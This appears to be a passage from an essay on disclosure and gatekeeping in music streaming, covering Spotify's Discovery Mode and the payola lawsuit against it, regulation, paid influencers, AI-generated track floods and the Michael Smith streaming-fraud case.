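This result is theoretical, and the model's terms are in one respect more favorable to labels than Spotify's. In the model, the discount applies only to the plays that steering adds, so a label with no existing advantage can't lose by enrolling, as it can under Spotify's terms. Gambato and Sandrini nonetheless oppose a blanket ban on such services, because the services could help little-known artists reach listeners who would never otherwise hear them.

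### What Spotify tells listeners

Spotify acknowledges on a public page that "commercial considerations" can affect its recommendations, including what a song or podcast costs the company and whether Spotify can earn money from it. The page describes Discovery Mode and mentions the commission, but gives no rate and names no songs. Spotify also includes a shorter notice in the app, under the "About" tab of personalised playlists.

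Someone who reads both will know that record labels have promoted some of the songs on Radio, but not which ones. This is like a radio station saying on its website that record companies pay it to play some records, but not identifying those records on air.

Spotify says that it recommends only songs a listener will probably enjoy, and that a label's signal makes a song more likely to play without guaranteeing it. Complete Music Update's *Music streaming services targeted as Texas Attorney General launches payola investigation* notes that Discovery Mode has its own website, so it is not a secret. These points are a good answer to comparisons with secret cash payments, but they are less convincing on disclosure, because the website is for artists and a disc jockey who takes $50 to play a record has to report the money even if he loves the record.

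### Capolongo v. Spotify

Genevieve Capolongo, a subscriber in New York, sued Spotify on 4 November 2025. Her *Class Action Complaint* (2025) called Discovery Mode a modern form of payola and accused the company of selling recommendations that it advertised as "made just for you". Capolongo liked independent artists such as Próxima Parada, but said Spotify kept offering her Drake, Zach Bryan and Justin Bieber. She wanted to represent everyone in the United States who had used the service, and asked for an order requiring Spotify to disclose when commercial incentives drive its choices.

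If a music app gives only a general notice about commercial considerations, listeners can't tell which songs are promoted, so they can't give those recommendations less weight.

The link between Discovery Mode and the songs Capolongo disliked was weaker. She named two features, Discover Weekly and an AI disc jockey called DJ, but Spotify says Discovery Mode doesn't operate in either. The company called her allegations "nonsense" and said that many independent musicians had embraced the programme, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify calls ‘payola’ lawsuit ‘nonsense’ as class action targets playlist practices*. A recommendation system may also suggest Drake because many people listen to him. To prove that a label's discount was responsible, she would have needed records of which songs were enrolled and when.

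The court did not rule on these questions. Spotify's terms of use require customers to resolve disputes individually through private arbitration, and Judge John Koeltl enforced that clause on 30 April 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify wins motion for arbitration in ‘payola’ lawsuit*. Capolongo had agreed to the terms when she created her account in 2021, and she kept using Spotify after it notified her of later versions by e-mail and pop-up. Koeltl permanently dismissed the class claims and paused the rest of the case until the arbitration ends.

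Capolongo put her own loss at roughly $5 to $21, and few people will go through arbitration for that. Levine (2026) explains in *Spotify Payola Class Action* that there is no settlement or payout, although people online promised $500 to every subscriber. That figure probably came from the complaint's request for actual damages or $500, whichever was greater, under New York's false advertising law.

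The pop-ups that defeated the class action also show that Spotify can notify its users conspicuously. It used them for the arbitration clause but put the notice about commercial influence under a tab.

### Which American laws apply

An arbitration clause that customers accept doesn't bind a state government. On 22 April 2026, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton sent formal demands for information to Spotify, Apple Music, Pandora, Amazon Music and YouTube Music. He wants to know whether labels, promoters or others have secretly paid the services for visibility, playlist places or higher rankings. He doesn't appear to have announced any findings.

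The inquiry rests on the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act. According to the law firm Benesch's *Texas Attorney General Targets Music Streaming "Payola"* (2026), the attorney general generally doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone or that a customer relied on what it said. One provision covers withholding information to draw people into a transaction they would otherwise have avoided. That could be hard to show for subscribers who pay $11.99 a month mainly to play albums they choose, but it would be easier for those who joined for the recommendations.

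Texas may also find arrangements less public than Discovery Mode, which is described on a web page for artists. For example, Complete Music Update says some labels may accept lower royalties in their licensing deals in return for promotion.

Eliot Spitzer showed in the 2000s that a state could use its deceptive-practices law against radio payola. Such laws are less specific than the broadcast rule, which requires a station to announce the payer's name when it plays the record. A streaming service has to guess what would keep its customers from being misled, and may not find out whether it guessed correctly until a court decides. Benesch adds that detailed rules from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could one day override state law here, though the FTC has adopted none on recommendations.

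The FTC's endorsement guides define an endorsement as an advertising message that consumers are likely to take for the opinion of somebody other than the advertiser. The endorser must clearly disclose any payment that might affect how much people trust the message, unless the audience would expect the payment. Capolongo's lawyers argued that a place on a playlist is an endorsement because listeners take it for Spotify's independent judgement.

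That argument fits a playlist compiled by an editor, but it fits Spotify Radio less well, because software predicts what each listener will enjoy and perhaps nobody at the company has an opinion of the song. The *Class Action Complaint* cites the guides as evidence of what the FTC considers deceptive, not as rules to be enforced directly.

### Advertising and ranking rules in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 regulates platforms more specifically. It requires them to label each advertisement as such when it appears, and to name the advertiser and, if different, whoever paid for it. This is close to the sponsorship announcement that American broadcasters must make.

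The act defines an advertisement as information that a platform presents in return for payment specifically for promoting it. A label that enrols in Discovery Mode gives up 30 percent of its royalty solely for promotion, so there is a good case for calling that payment. Spotify could reply that the label has bought only a better chance of a recommendation. It is also unclear how far the act covers music licensed from record companies, since its rules for platforms mainly concern material that users supply.

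Another part of the act requires platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations and any options people have for changing them. This requirement applies to the system as a whole, so platforms don't have to explain why they recommended a particular item. Spotify's public page lists a listener's history, location, language and the habits of similar users among its factors. A list like this can satisfy the rule without identifying any promoted songs.

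EU consumer law goes further for search results, requiring companies that answer a consumer's search to clearly disclose any payment for a higher ranking. The preamble to the 2019 directive that added this rule counts a higher commission as payment, and Discovery Mode involves much the same exchange. But Radio and Autoplay choose songs for people who haven't searched for anything, so the rule probably doesn't apply to them.

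### What a place on a playlist is worth

Playlists made by people are a more familiar target for promoters. Spotify forbids paid placement, but Capolongo's lawyers cite a 2015 newspaper report that a place cost from $2,000 on a playlist with a modest following to $10,000 on the largest. Some curators instead took "consultancy fees" of $100 to $150 to listen to a track. Disc jockeys made much the same excuse in 1960, calling their payments listening fees.

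The value of a place on a playlist varies greatly. The complaint cites an estimate by the economists Luis Aguiar and Joel Waldfogel that Today's Top Hits, one of Spotify's most popular playlists, adds almost 20 million plays to a song, worth between $116,000 and $163,000 in royalties. At those rates, a label that paid $10,000 for a place would need between 1.2 and 1.7 million extra plays to recover the money, and a playlist of that size could add more than ten times that many.

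An ordinary playlist is a much worse investment. In the study of more than 200,000 playlist additions described earlier, adding a song to one playlist raised its plays by an average of 8.5 percent. A song would already need roughly three to four million plays for that increase to repay $2,000. Labels that pay for smaller playlists are either overpaying or hoping that the extra plays will lead Spotify's software to recommend the song more widely.

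Playlists also compete with each other for attention, and the service decides the outcome. INFORMS's *New Research* describes a study of 34,483 playlists by professional curators. A playlist gained about 1 percent more followers when Spotify featured it on the app's search page, twice the daily gain from adding a major-label superstar. A curator can sell a place on a playlist, but much of that place's value depends on where Spotify puts the playlist.

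### Music that costs the service less

A service may also favour certain music because it is cheap. Gambato and Sandrini cite a January 2025 article in Harper's Magazine in which the journalist Liz Pelly suggested that Spotify might be getting outside companies to produce inexpensive music by "ghost artists", which it would then promote in its own playlists. Many of those playlists are for studying, exercising or doing chores, when people give little thought to who is playing.

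Small savings per play add up. If a service paid $5 per thousand plays for ordinary music and $2 for music it had commissioned, it would save $15,000 a month by giving commissioned tracks half the places on a single sleep playlist with ten million monthly plays.

Radio stations had less reason to do this, because their blanket licences made an obscure record cost the same to play as a hit. They also ran more risk, because a listener who disliked a song might change the station. Gambato and Sandrini point out that a streaming customer can skip to the next track without leaving the service.

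Listeners wouldn't learn about any of this from payment disclosure, because nobody has paid the service to play anything. The FCC's failed rule on owners' interests would have come closer to covering it. Spotify admits that the cost of content may influence its recommendations, but doesn't explain where or how often.

### Influencers

Labels also pay people to recommend songs on TikTok and Instagram. NPR's *Music influencers are getting paid to promote songs* (2026) is based on interviews with five music influencers who often accept such payments without telling their followers. Carly Bogie, who has over 80,000 followers, charges $150 to $400 a video. Another, with 1.1 million, charges about $300 to $600. Disc jockeys in small markets once took $25 to $50 a week, which Capolongo's lawyers convert to $330 to $660 in today's money, about what a single post costs now.

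The label or its agency asks the influencer for a list of prices, approves a draft of the video and pays after the influencer posts it. The influencer with 1.1 million followers said labels and agencies often explicitly ask influencers not to disclose the promotion, because disclosure would "hurt the performance of the content". All five influencers said they promote only songs they would probably have recommended anyway.

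One of the five interviewees said of the many creators he talks to that "no one discloses it", but five interviews are too few to establish how often influencers disclose such deals. Undisclosed promotion also occurs outside music. Indicator found thousands of videos, mostly on TikTok, in which young people praised AI study tools such as Jenni AI without revealing that the posts were paid promotions.

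The FTC's guidelines require influencers to disclose payments, and for a video the FTC recommends doing so in the caption, on the screen and aloud. The FTC has been less definite about payments for using a song. In October 2024, it indicated that creators might not have to disclose them, according to Tubefilter's *Music promoters are paying to put songs in TikTok videos* (2024). In 2026, it told NPR that it judges each situation separately.

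Treating songs differently has some logic. An influencer who calls a song her favourite has endorsed it, but if she only dances to it, she hasn't expressed an opinion. A radio station would have to announce the payment in both cases, because the broadcast rule depends on the payment and not on what anyone says about the record. Bryson Keith, another influencer, gave NPR a different reason: "no one's really buying anything." But the label earns royalties when his followers stream the song, even if they don't pay for it themselves.

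Some labels now pay by results, for example $2 for every thousand views. A video with 5,000 views earns $10, and one with a million earns $2,000. This costs the label less than a flat fee of $400 until the video reaches 200,000 views. Anyone who can edit a clip can join these campaigns, so a regulator would have to look for hundreds of small payments to obscure accounts.

An agency can also promote artists through fake fan accounts. In spring 2026 the founders of the marketing agency Chaotic Good Projects described on a podcast how they create these accounts to post about the artists they represent. The Fader's *How music promo learned to blend into your feed* (2026) quotes one founder's advice to "post 100 times saying that was the best performance of the year" after a television appearance.

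AGG's *A 'Psy Op' in Indie Rock* identifies possible legal trouble for the agency, the band's team and any label involved. Unlike a paid influencer, who may sincerely like the song, a fake fan has no real opinion to which a payment disclosure could apply.

### Advertisements in chatbots

Chatbots began to carry advertising too. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT for American users on its free and cheapest paid plans. It said the ads would be labeled, would appear separately from the answers and would not influence them. Ads on those terms work like radio commercials between songs.

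Payment for a place inside the answer would be closer to payola. For example, a manufacturer might pay to raise the chance that a chatbot suggests its dishwasher from 20 to 30 percent. A user who asks for a quiet dishwasher then gets three suggestions that read the same with or without the payment, and takes them for the chatbot's best advice.

Payment could also affect the wording. A chatbot might mention the same three dishwashers whether or not a sponsor paid, but describe the sponsor's slightly more warmly. Spotify could label a promoted song, but a chatbot's answer might contain no separate item to label. The company would then have to label the whole answer or, as OpenAI promised to do, keep sponsors from influencing the text.

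### Payment that changes the odds

When Spotify's Radio feature plays an enrolled song, it might have played the song anyway. If enrolling raises the chance of selection from 2 to 3 percent, about 200 of every 300 plays would have happened without it, and nobody can tell which 100 plays enrollment caused. A notice reading "You are hearing this because the label paid" would be wrong for about two-thirds of plays.

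The broadcast rule avoids this difficulty, because a station must announce a payment even if it would have played the record for nothing. The same approach would work for Discovery Mode. Spotify could display the notice "The label accepts a lower royalty on this play, which makes us more likely to choose the song" beside each enrolled song. The notice would be true every time, and Spotify must already know which plays it applies to, because it deducts a fee from each one.

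To measure how much enrolling a song increases its plays, Spotify could switch off the promotional signal in a random sample of listening sessions. If a song gets 20,000 plays in a million sessions with the signal and 14,000 in a million without it, the signal accounts for 6,000 of the 20,000 plays, or 30 percent. More generally, if enrolling multiplies a song's plays by w, the share of plays due to enrolling is 1 − 1/w.

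A label breaks even when the deal raises a song's plays by 43 percent. At that point, the deal accounts for 30 percent of the plays, the same percentage as the fee. So if a label cares only about royalties from Radio, Autoplay and the Mixes, and earns at least as much from them as it would by leaving, the deal accounts for at least 30 percent of its song's plays there. A label may accept a smaller share if it expects listeners to come back and play the song at the full royalty.

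But the answer depends on the comparison. In the earlier example, when all ten songs have enrolled, each gets as many plays as it would if Discovery Mode didn't exist, yet any label that dropped out alone would lose 47 percent of its plays. A listener who wants to know how promotion has changed what she hears needs to know what would happen if the signal were switched off for every song, while a label deciding whether to enrol needs to know what would happen if it were switched off for one.

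Marking individual songs would have drawbacks. If most songs in a session carried a mark, listeners would soon stop noticing it. They might also assume that Spotify had chosen the unmarked songs purely to please them, although the cost of content can influence those choices too. Many people listen with their phone in a pocket and wouldn't see a mark. A spoken announcement would reach them, but they would probably dislike it as much as radio stations expected their listeners to dislike on-air announcements.

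Spotify could also publish the list of enrolled songs each month. Researchers could then compare a song's plays before, during and after a campaign, as the FCC can with iHeart's airplay reports. They could estimate how much the payments affect how often a song is played without tracing individual plays.

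## How gatekeepers respond to floods of cheap content

Deezer, the streaming service that labels AI music, received about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in January 2025 and close to 75,000 in April 2026. By October it was receiving nearly 90,000, as Wendel (2026) reports in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*. On peak days, AI tracks made up more than half of all deliveries.

At three minutes each, 90,000 tracks a day last 4,500 hours. More than 560 people would have to listen for eight hours a day to keep up, so gatekeepers have had to find ways to refuse, hide or not pay for work that nobody has heard.

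### Many uploads, few listeners

Fully AI-generated tracks get only 1 to 3 percent of the plays on Deezer, and in 2025 up to 85 percent of those plays were fraudulent ones generated by software. If that share still holds, people listening to AI tracks account for as little as 0.15 to 0.45 percent of all plays on Deezer.

Deezer licenses its detection software to other companies, so it benefits when the volume of AI-generated music looks alarming. But the streaming service Tidal, which uses a different company's detector, has found much the same thing. *TIDAL Bans 100% AI Music, Deleting 29 Million Tracks* (Houghton, 2026) reports that 43 percent of the tracks Tidal received over 90 days in autumn 2026 were wholly AI-generated, and that the figure passed 60 percent on 6 November. Tidal has tagged about 27 million such tracks, or 6.3 percent of its catalogue, and 96 percent of them had no plays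 in three months.

The 96 percent figure exaggerates the difference between AI and human tracks, because plenty of human music goes unheard too. The data company Luminate counted 45.6 million tracks with no plays on any streaming service in 2023, about a quarter of the total. The share of human tracks with no plays would be higher on a service as small as Tidal over only three months, though AI tracks probably still do much worse.

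Some AI tracks reach people without their knowledge. Deezer checked the libraries of more than 53,000 people who joined from other services in October 2026, and found at least one fully AI-generated track in 57 percent of them. In a survey, 74 percent of streaming users thought they had none, though the two figures describe different people. The 57 percent is compatible with AI music's tiny share of listening, because in a library of 1,000 songs, a chance of about one in 1,200 that any given song is AI-generated would be enough to produce it.

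### Bans

In January 2026, Bandcamp, where musicians sell recordings directly to fans, banned music made wholly or substantially by AI. It asks users to report suspect tracks and reserves the right to remove music on suspicion alone. A musician whose synthesiser sounds artificial may therefore have to prove that she played it.

Tidal will start deleting wholly AI-generated tracks on 9 December 2026. It expects to remove 29 million by early 2027 and to reject 80,000 to 85,000 more every day. Earlier in the year it had tried labelling these tracks and refusing to pay for them, but people kept uploading them. Distributors typically send a track to many services at once, so one small service's refusal to pay gives uploaders little reason to stop. For the same reason, the ban will probably remove these tracks from Tidal's catalogue without much reducing the number people generate.

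The maker of Tidal's detector claims that it wrongly flags fewer than 0.02 percent of human tracks. Tidal has about 400 million tracks that it hasn't tagged as AI, so this rate could mean up to 80,000 wrongful deletions, plus about 20 wrongful rejections a day. Musicians would suffer nearly all the harm, since Tidal loses almost nothing when it deletes a song that few people play. A star's record company could call Tidal to fix the mistake, but a little-known singer would lose her listeners there and have to find somebody to complain to.

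Tidal has tried to limit such mistakes by exempting AI-assisted music from its ban. A song with a human singer and an AI-generated backing track can stay. This protects many working musicians, but it also lets uploaders get around the ban easily by recording a few lines of singing over a generated track.

Tidal also forbids distributors, the companies that deliver independent musicians' work to streaming services, from sending it wholly AI-generated tracks. If a distributor loses access to a service, so do all its customers, whereas wrongly rejecting one musician costs it a single annual fee. It therefore has good reason to reject anything doubtful. Gouveia (2026) argues in *The AI Purge Has Begun* that real artists are already losing their music because software can't tell who is human, and blames the distributor DistroKid in particular. The essay is angry commentary and doesn't establish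 how often this happens, but distributors do have the incentive it describes.

### Hiding tracks without deleting them

Deezer keeps fully AI-generated tracks available but labels them and leaves them out of its recommendations and editors' playlists. Between January 2025 and August 2026, it removed more than 42 million tracks from recommendations. By the end of 2026, it plans to let users exclude AI music from their search results.

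These measures haven't discouraged uploads, which grew about ninefold after Deezer began detecting AI tracks. They may have limited listening, but it is hard to know how many plays the tracks would otherwise have had. Belfiore (2026), in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour*, reports that Deezer now also plans to delete tracks that are linked to fraud or that nobody has played for months. Deezer can delete unplayed tracks without judging whether they are AI-generated, but it could easily delete an unknown band's songs too.

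In 2026, Spotify excluded more than 50 million tracks it considered spam or "slop" from recommendations (EconoTimes, *Spotify Excludes More Than 50 Million Tracks From Recommendations*, 2026). Most news coverage also cited more than 75 million spam tracks deleted outright. Spotify didn't say what period the deletions covered, and it had already announced a total of more than 75 million in September 2025, though *Spotify’s war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions* (McNeal, 2026) presents them as part of the same campaign. Neither number is a count of AI music, since people can make spam without AI, for example by uploading the same recording under hundreds of titles.

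Spotify also gives AI-generated artists an "AI Persona" badge and keeps their music out of recommended playlists, according to Stereogum's *Spotify Rolls Out AI Persona Badges* (2026). This is in tension with its promise not to rank a song lower because of an AI credit. A singer can disclose AI drums without losing rank, but artists who are close to being classed as AI personas have a reason to disclose as little as possible, since that classification would keep them out of recommended playlists.

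Wrongly excluding a song from recommendations does less damage than wrongly deleting it, because existing fans can still find it, but the exclusion is much harder to notice. A new band that Spotify never recommends can't easily tell whether a filter has excluded its music or listeners don't like it. An established band depends less on recommendations because its fans will search for it by name.

### Thresholds and lost income

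Gatekeepers can also let everything in but make mass uploading unprofitable. Since 2024 Spotify has paid recording royalties only on tracks with at least 1,000 plays in the previous 12 months. At a royalty of $5 per thousand plays, this rule would cost a single track less than $5 a year, but an uploader with a million tracks at 500 plays each would lose $2.5 million.

The threshold doesn't use a detector, so it produces no false accusations, but it costs unknown musicians money by design. A songwriter with 20 songs at 900 plays each earns nothing for those 18,000 plays instead of $90. The money goes to the owners of more popular songs.

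YouTube responds to cheap content by taking away advertising income. In July 2025 it clarified that creators can't earn money from mass-produced or repetitive videos, whether or not they used AI. In March it had already suspended advertising income for Screen Culture and KH Studio, two popular channels that mixed film clips with AI-generated images to make fake trailers for real films. The suspension followed an investigation by the trade publication Deadline. The channels got the income back by adding phrases such as "concept trailer" to their video titles. The phrases later disappeared, and YouTube deleted both channels in December.

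The channels labelled their videos only while their income depended on it. Deadline also found that several Hollywood studios had claimed the advertising income from fake trailers for their films instead of having the trailers taken down. Like radio stations that took a promoter's money, the studios earned from the practice that misled their audience.

Loss of income has little effect on beginners on YouTube, who can't get a share of the advertising money until they have 1,000 subscribers. It is a greater threat to someone who has just passed that mark with, say, a series of history lessons that all use the same voice and format, because a reviewer might mistake them for mass-produced content.

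### Quotas and closed submissions

In September 2023 Amazon limited publishers on its self-publishing service, Kindle Direct Publishing, to three new titles a day. The limit doesn't affect an author who writes one book a year. A small press moving 90 old titles onto the service has to spread them over a month, but that is a mild inconvenience, and Amazon can enforce the limit without guessing how the books were written. The limit is also very loose, since one account can still publish 1,095 books a year.

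Amazon also requires publishers to tell it about AI-generated text, images and translations, but it doesn't pass this information on to readers. In effect, it has adopted payola law's reporting requirement but not the requirement to inform the audience.

Clarkesworld, an American science fiction magazine, closed submissions on 20 February 2023. It had received about 700 human-written stories and 500 machine-written ones that month. Its editor, Neil Clarke, blamed the machine-written submissions on people who promoted AI writing as a way to make quick money. The magazine paid 12 cents a word, so a 5,000-word story would earn $600. Somebody still had to open the machine-written stories, although most were bad and easy to recognise.

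The magazine reopened about three weeks later with better filtering. At February's rate, human authors would have sent it around 700 stories while it was closed. Clarke had considered other defences but disliked their effect on newcomers. A submission fee would keep out writers who couldn't afford it, and accepting work only from known authors would defeat the purpose of an open magazine. He worried particularly about writers in other countries, because blocking the regions that produced the most spam would block them too.

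Closing submissions formally treats every author equally, but it shuts out unpublished writers, who have no other way to get their work considered. Editors can still invite work from authors they know.

### Charts and human guarantees

In January 2026 a folk-pop song credited to an artist called Jacub reached the top of Spotify's Swedish chart with about 5 million plays. The record industry body IFPI Sweden kept it off the official national chart because the song was mainly AI-generated. The song's producers replied that experienced human songwriters had used AI as a tool.

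According to Deezer, 60 percent of people think fully AI-generated tracks should stay out of the major charts. Exclusion keeps human musicians from losing chart places, which bring publicity and airplay. But a chart is supposed to measure what people listen to. Leaving out a song that millions of people played misleads the public about what is popular, just as bought plays do, although the exclusion rule is at least public.

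Small charts are vulnerable for a different reason, which is that a top position can be bought cheaply. In November 2025 an AI-generated country song, "Walk My Walk" by Breaking Rust, led Billboard's chart of country downloads with about 3,000 sales. At $1.29 each, those downloads cost less than $4,000. Someone could buy the position this way with a human song as easily as with an AI one, though these figures don't show that anyone did.

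iHeartMedia has turned the absence of AI into a selling point. Its "guaranteed human" policy of November 2025 promises no AI presenters and no songs in which a synthetic singer passes for a person. Its disc jockeys mention the promise on the air every hour. The policy doesn't exclude AI-generated drums behind a real singer, and iHeart continues to use AI in other parts of its business.

iHeart's guarantee probably makes little difference to unknown musicians, since big radio stations rarely played them before. A singer whose heavily processed voice sounded artificial might lose her chance, while mistaking an AI-generated song for a human one would embarrass iHeart. Listeners also can't tell from the guarantee whether a station was compensated for playing a song. A song could meet the guarantee and still be on the air because the singer had agreed to perform for free, the kind of deal the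 FCC was investigating at iHeart when the company introduced the policy.

### How fake plays take real money

Streaming services generally divide a percentage of their revenue among rights holders in proportion to plays. Money paid to a fraudster therefore leaves less for everyone else, as Cooke (2026) explains in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*.

Suppose a service has a million subscribers, each paying $10 a month, and puts $7 of each subscription into the royalty pool. If each subscriber plays 1,400 songs a month, the pool pays $5 per thousand plays. A fraudster then opens 1,000 accounts and has software play his AI-generated tracks 636 times a day on each account.

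| Monthly figures | Without bots | With 1,000 bot accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Royalty pool | $7,000,000 | $7,007,000 |
| Total plays | 1,400 million | 1,419 million |
| Royalty per thousand plays | $5.00 | $4.94 |
| Income of a band with 100,000 plays | $500 | $494 |
| Fraudster's income | – | $94,200 |

The fraudster spends $10,000 on subscriptions and makes a profit of about $84,000. The other rights holders together lose about $87,000, but the band loses only $6 and is unlikely to notice. If fake plays make up a small share of the total, everyone else's income falls by roughly that share.

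The scheme works because a bot account pays in $7 and takes out $94. Some people in the industry would prefer to divide each subscriber's money only among the songs that subscriber played. A bot account could then take out at most the $7 it put in, and the fraudster would lose $3 on every account he hadn't stolen.

Tracks that nobody plays take nothing from the royalty pool. Landymore (2026) writes in *Tidal Bans AI Music, Moves to Delete 29 Million Slop Songs* that the AI tracks would have cut into real musicians' income if Tidal hadn't removed them, but that can be true only of the 4 percent with any plays. The other 96 percent cause different problems, such as taking up storage and cluttering search results.

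### The Michael Smith case

Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, ran such a scheme from 2017 to 2024. In 2017 he calculated that his bots could produce 661,440 plays a day and earn $1,207,128 a year, according to Lewis Silkin's *AI hits a sour note in US streaming fraud lawsuit* (2024). That is half a cent a play. According to the indictment, the daily total came from 1,040 accounts each playing 636 songs a day, or one every two and a quarter minutes.

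Smith began by using bots to play his own music, but so many plays of a few songs would have stood out. He turned to AI to get more songs. The chief executive of an AI music company and a promoter supplied him with thousands of tracks a month, and in 2018 he wrote that he needed "a TON of songs fast" to get around the services' anti-fraud policies. A total of 661,440 plays a day would average 6,614 per song across 100 songs, but only about three across 200,000. Spotify's later payment threshold of 1,000 plays a year wouldn't have stopped him, because three plays a day add up to more than that.

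Novaknown's *Flagged as Abuse in 2018, Michael Smith's AI-song Bots Kept Getting Paid* (2026), which draws on court filings, reports that a distributor flagged one of Smith's songs in March 2018 and threatened in October to remove his releases. Smith denied any fraud and decided to use more songs with fewer plays each. The Mechanical Licensing Collective, which pays songwriters for streaming in the United States, asked how he could produce so much music so quickly. Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m* reports that Smith and his representatives denied using AI. The Collective withheld its share of the royalties, but the streaming services kept paying.

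The individual songs looked harmless, but together the bots produced 80.9 million plays in one month of 2023, according to WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026). Novaknown adds that these were plays on YouTube Music's family plans, where Taylor Swift's whole catalogue had 9.3 million that month. Counting plays by payee instead of by song would have put Smith near the top of the list.

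Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud in March 2026 and agreed to give up more than $8 million. On 6 October, Judge John Koeltl sentenced him to 18 months in prison (US Department of Justice, *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*, 2026). Prosecutors had asked for nearly four years. Koeltl had also sent the Spotify payola suit to arbitration that spring.

Smith's lawyers called the losses "a drop in an ocean" and argued that no individual musician had suffered much. The worked example above suggests they were right about the individual losses, which are small because the pool spreads them widely. That is a poor defence, since it would also excuse stealing a dollar from each of eight million people. Koeltl called the fraud "extremely serious" and pointed to how long it had lasted.

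The sentence may deter others from faking plays, because music companies had told the court that people saw little legal risk in it. The conviction was the first of its kind in the United States. A Danish court had sentenced another man to 18 months for using bots to play 689 tracks, and an appeals court increased his sentence to two years in February 2025.

Payment disclosure and AI labels would have been little use against Smith. He used bots to fake an audience, much as Universal had used paid callers to radio stations, instead of paying a gatekeeper to play his songs. An AI label might have alerted an investigator, but the bots would have played the songs anyway. The crime would have been the same if humans had written every track, though much more expensive to commit.

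### Cheap records and cheap tracks

In the 1950s, a glut of new singles helped make it worth paying disc jockeys for airplay. AI has made listeners' attention much scarcer, but extra releases raise the price of exposure only if somebody expects them to sell. Most AI tracks get no listeners, so the price of a playlist spot should barely change.

There is little direct evidence of how that price has changed. Paid influencers, paid playlist placements and Spotify's Discovery Mode all existed before AI tracks became common, so the flood of AI tracks can't have created the market for promotion. It could still increase demand from human musicians who fear that nobody will find them otherwise.

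The stronger effect is probably on whom gatekeepers will consider. Suppose a playlist editor finds one song worth using in every 100 that strangers send in. At three minutes a song, each find takes five hours. If strangers also start sending an equal number of useless AI tracks, each find takes ten hours. A trusted record label supplies one good song in every 20, so finding one there takes an hour. The AI tracks therefore make the label's songs ten times as efficient a use of the editor's time as strangers' songs, up from five times.

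If a detector removes 99 percent of the AI tracks, the editor's search takes about five hours again, and unknown musicians are hardly worse off than before unless it removes their tracks by mistake. So whether the flood shuts out newcomers depends partly on how well gatekeepers can filter it and whether they correct their errors.

Much of the filtering is moving to distributors. Tidal holds them responsible for what they deliver, and Spotify charges labels and distributors for tracks with large numbers of fake plays. If a few large distributors decide whose music counts as human, they would be worth influencing, as were the programme directors who took over from disc jockeys after 1960. So far, though, the pressure on distributors has been to reject music.

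Market concentration data doesn't yet show gatekeepers retreating to established suppliers. According to Spotify's annual reports, the share of plays from the three major record companies and Merlin, which negotiates for independent labels, fell from 87 percent in 2017 to 74 percent in 2023. Cheap recording software and online distribution let millions of people release music in those years, and suppliers outside the big licensing deals gained share, as independent labels had in the 1950s.

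But the figures mostly predate the surge in AI-generated music, and the people who gained in those years made music that others wanted to hear. If gatekeepers are now restricting access, the big licensors' share should stop falling or start to rise. Even then, AI might not be the reason, because a few very successful albums or a change in Spotify's recommendations could have the same effect.

Large record companies can also take part in AI music through licensing deals that unknown uploaders lack. Tidal traced 94 percent of its AI-tagged tracks to the music generator Suno, which signed a licensing agreement with Warner Music in November 2025. Spotify hides millions of tracks from its recommendations, but it has made deals that will let subscribers create AI remixes of licensed songs, with record companies sharing the income.
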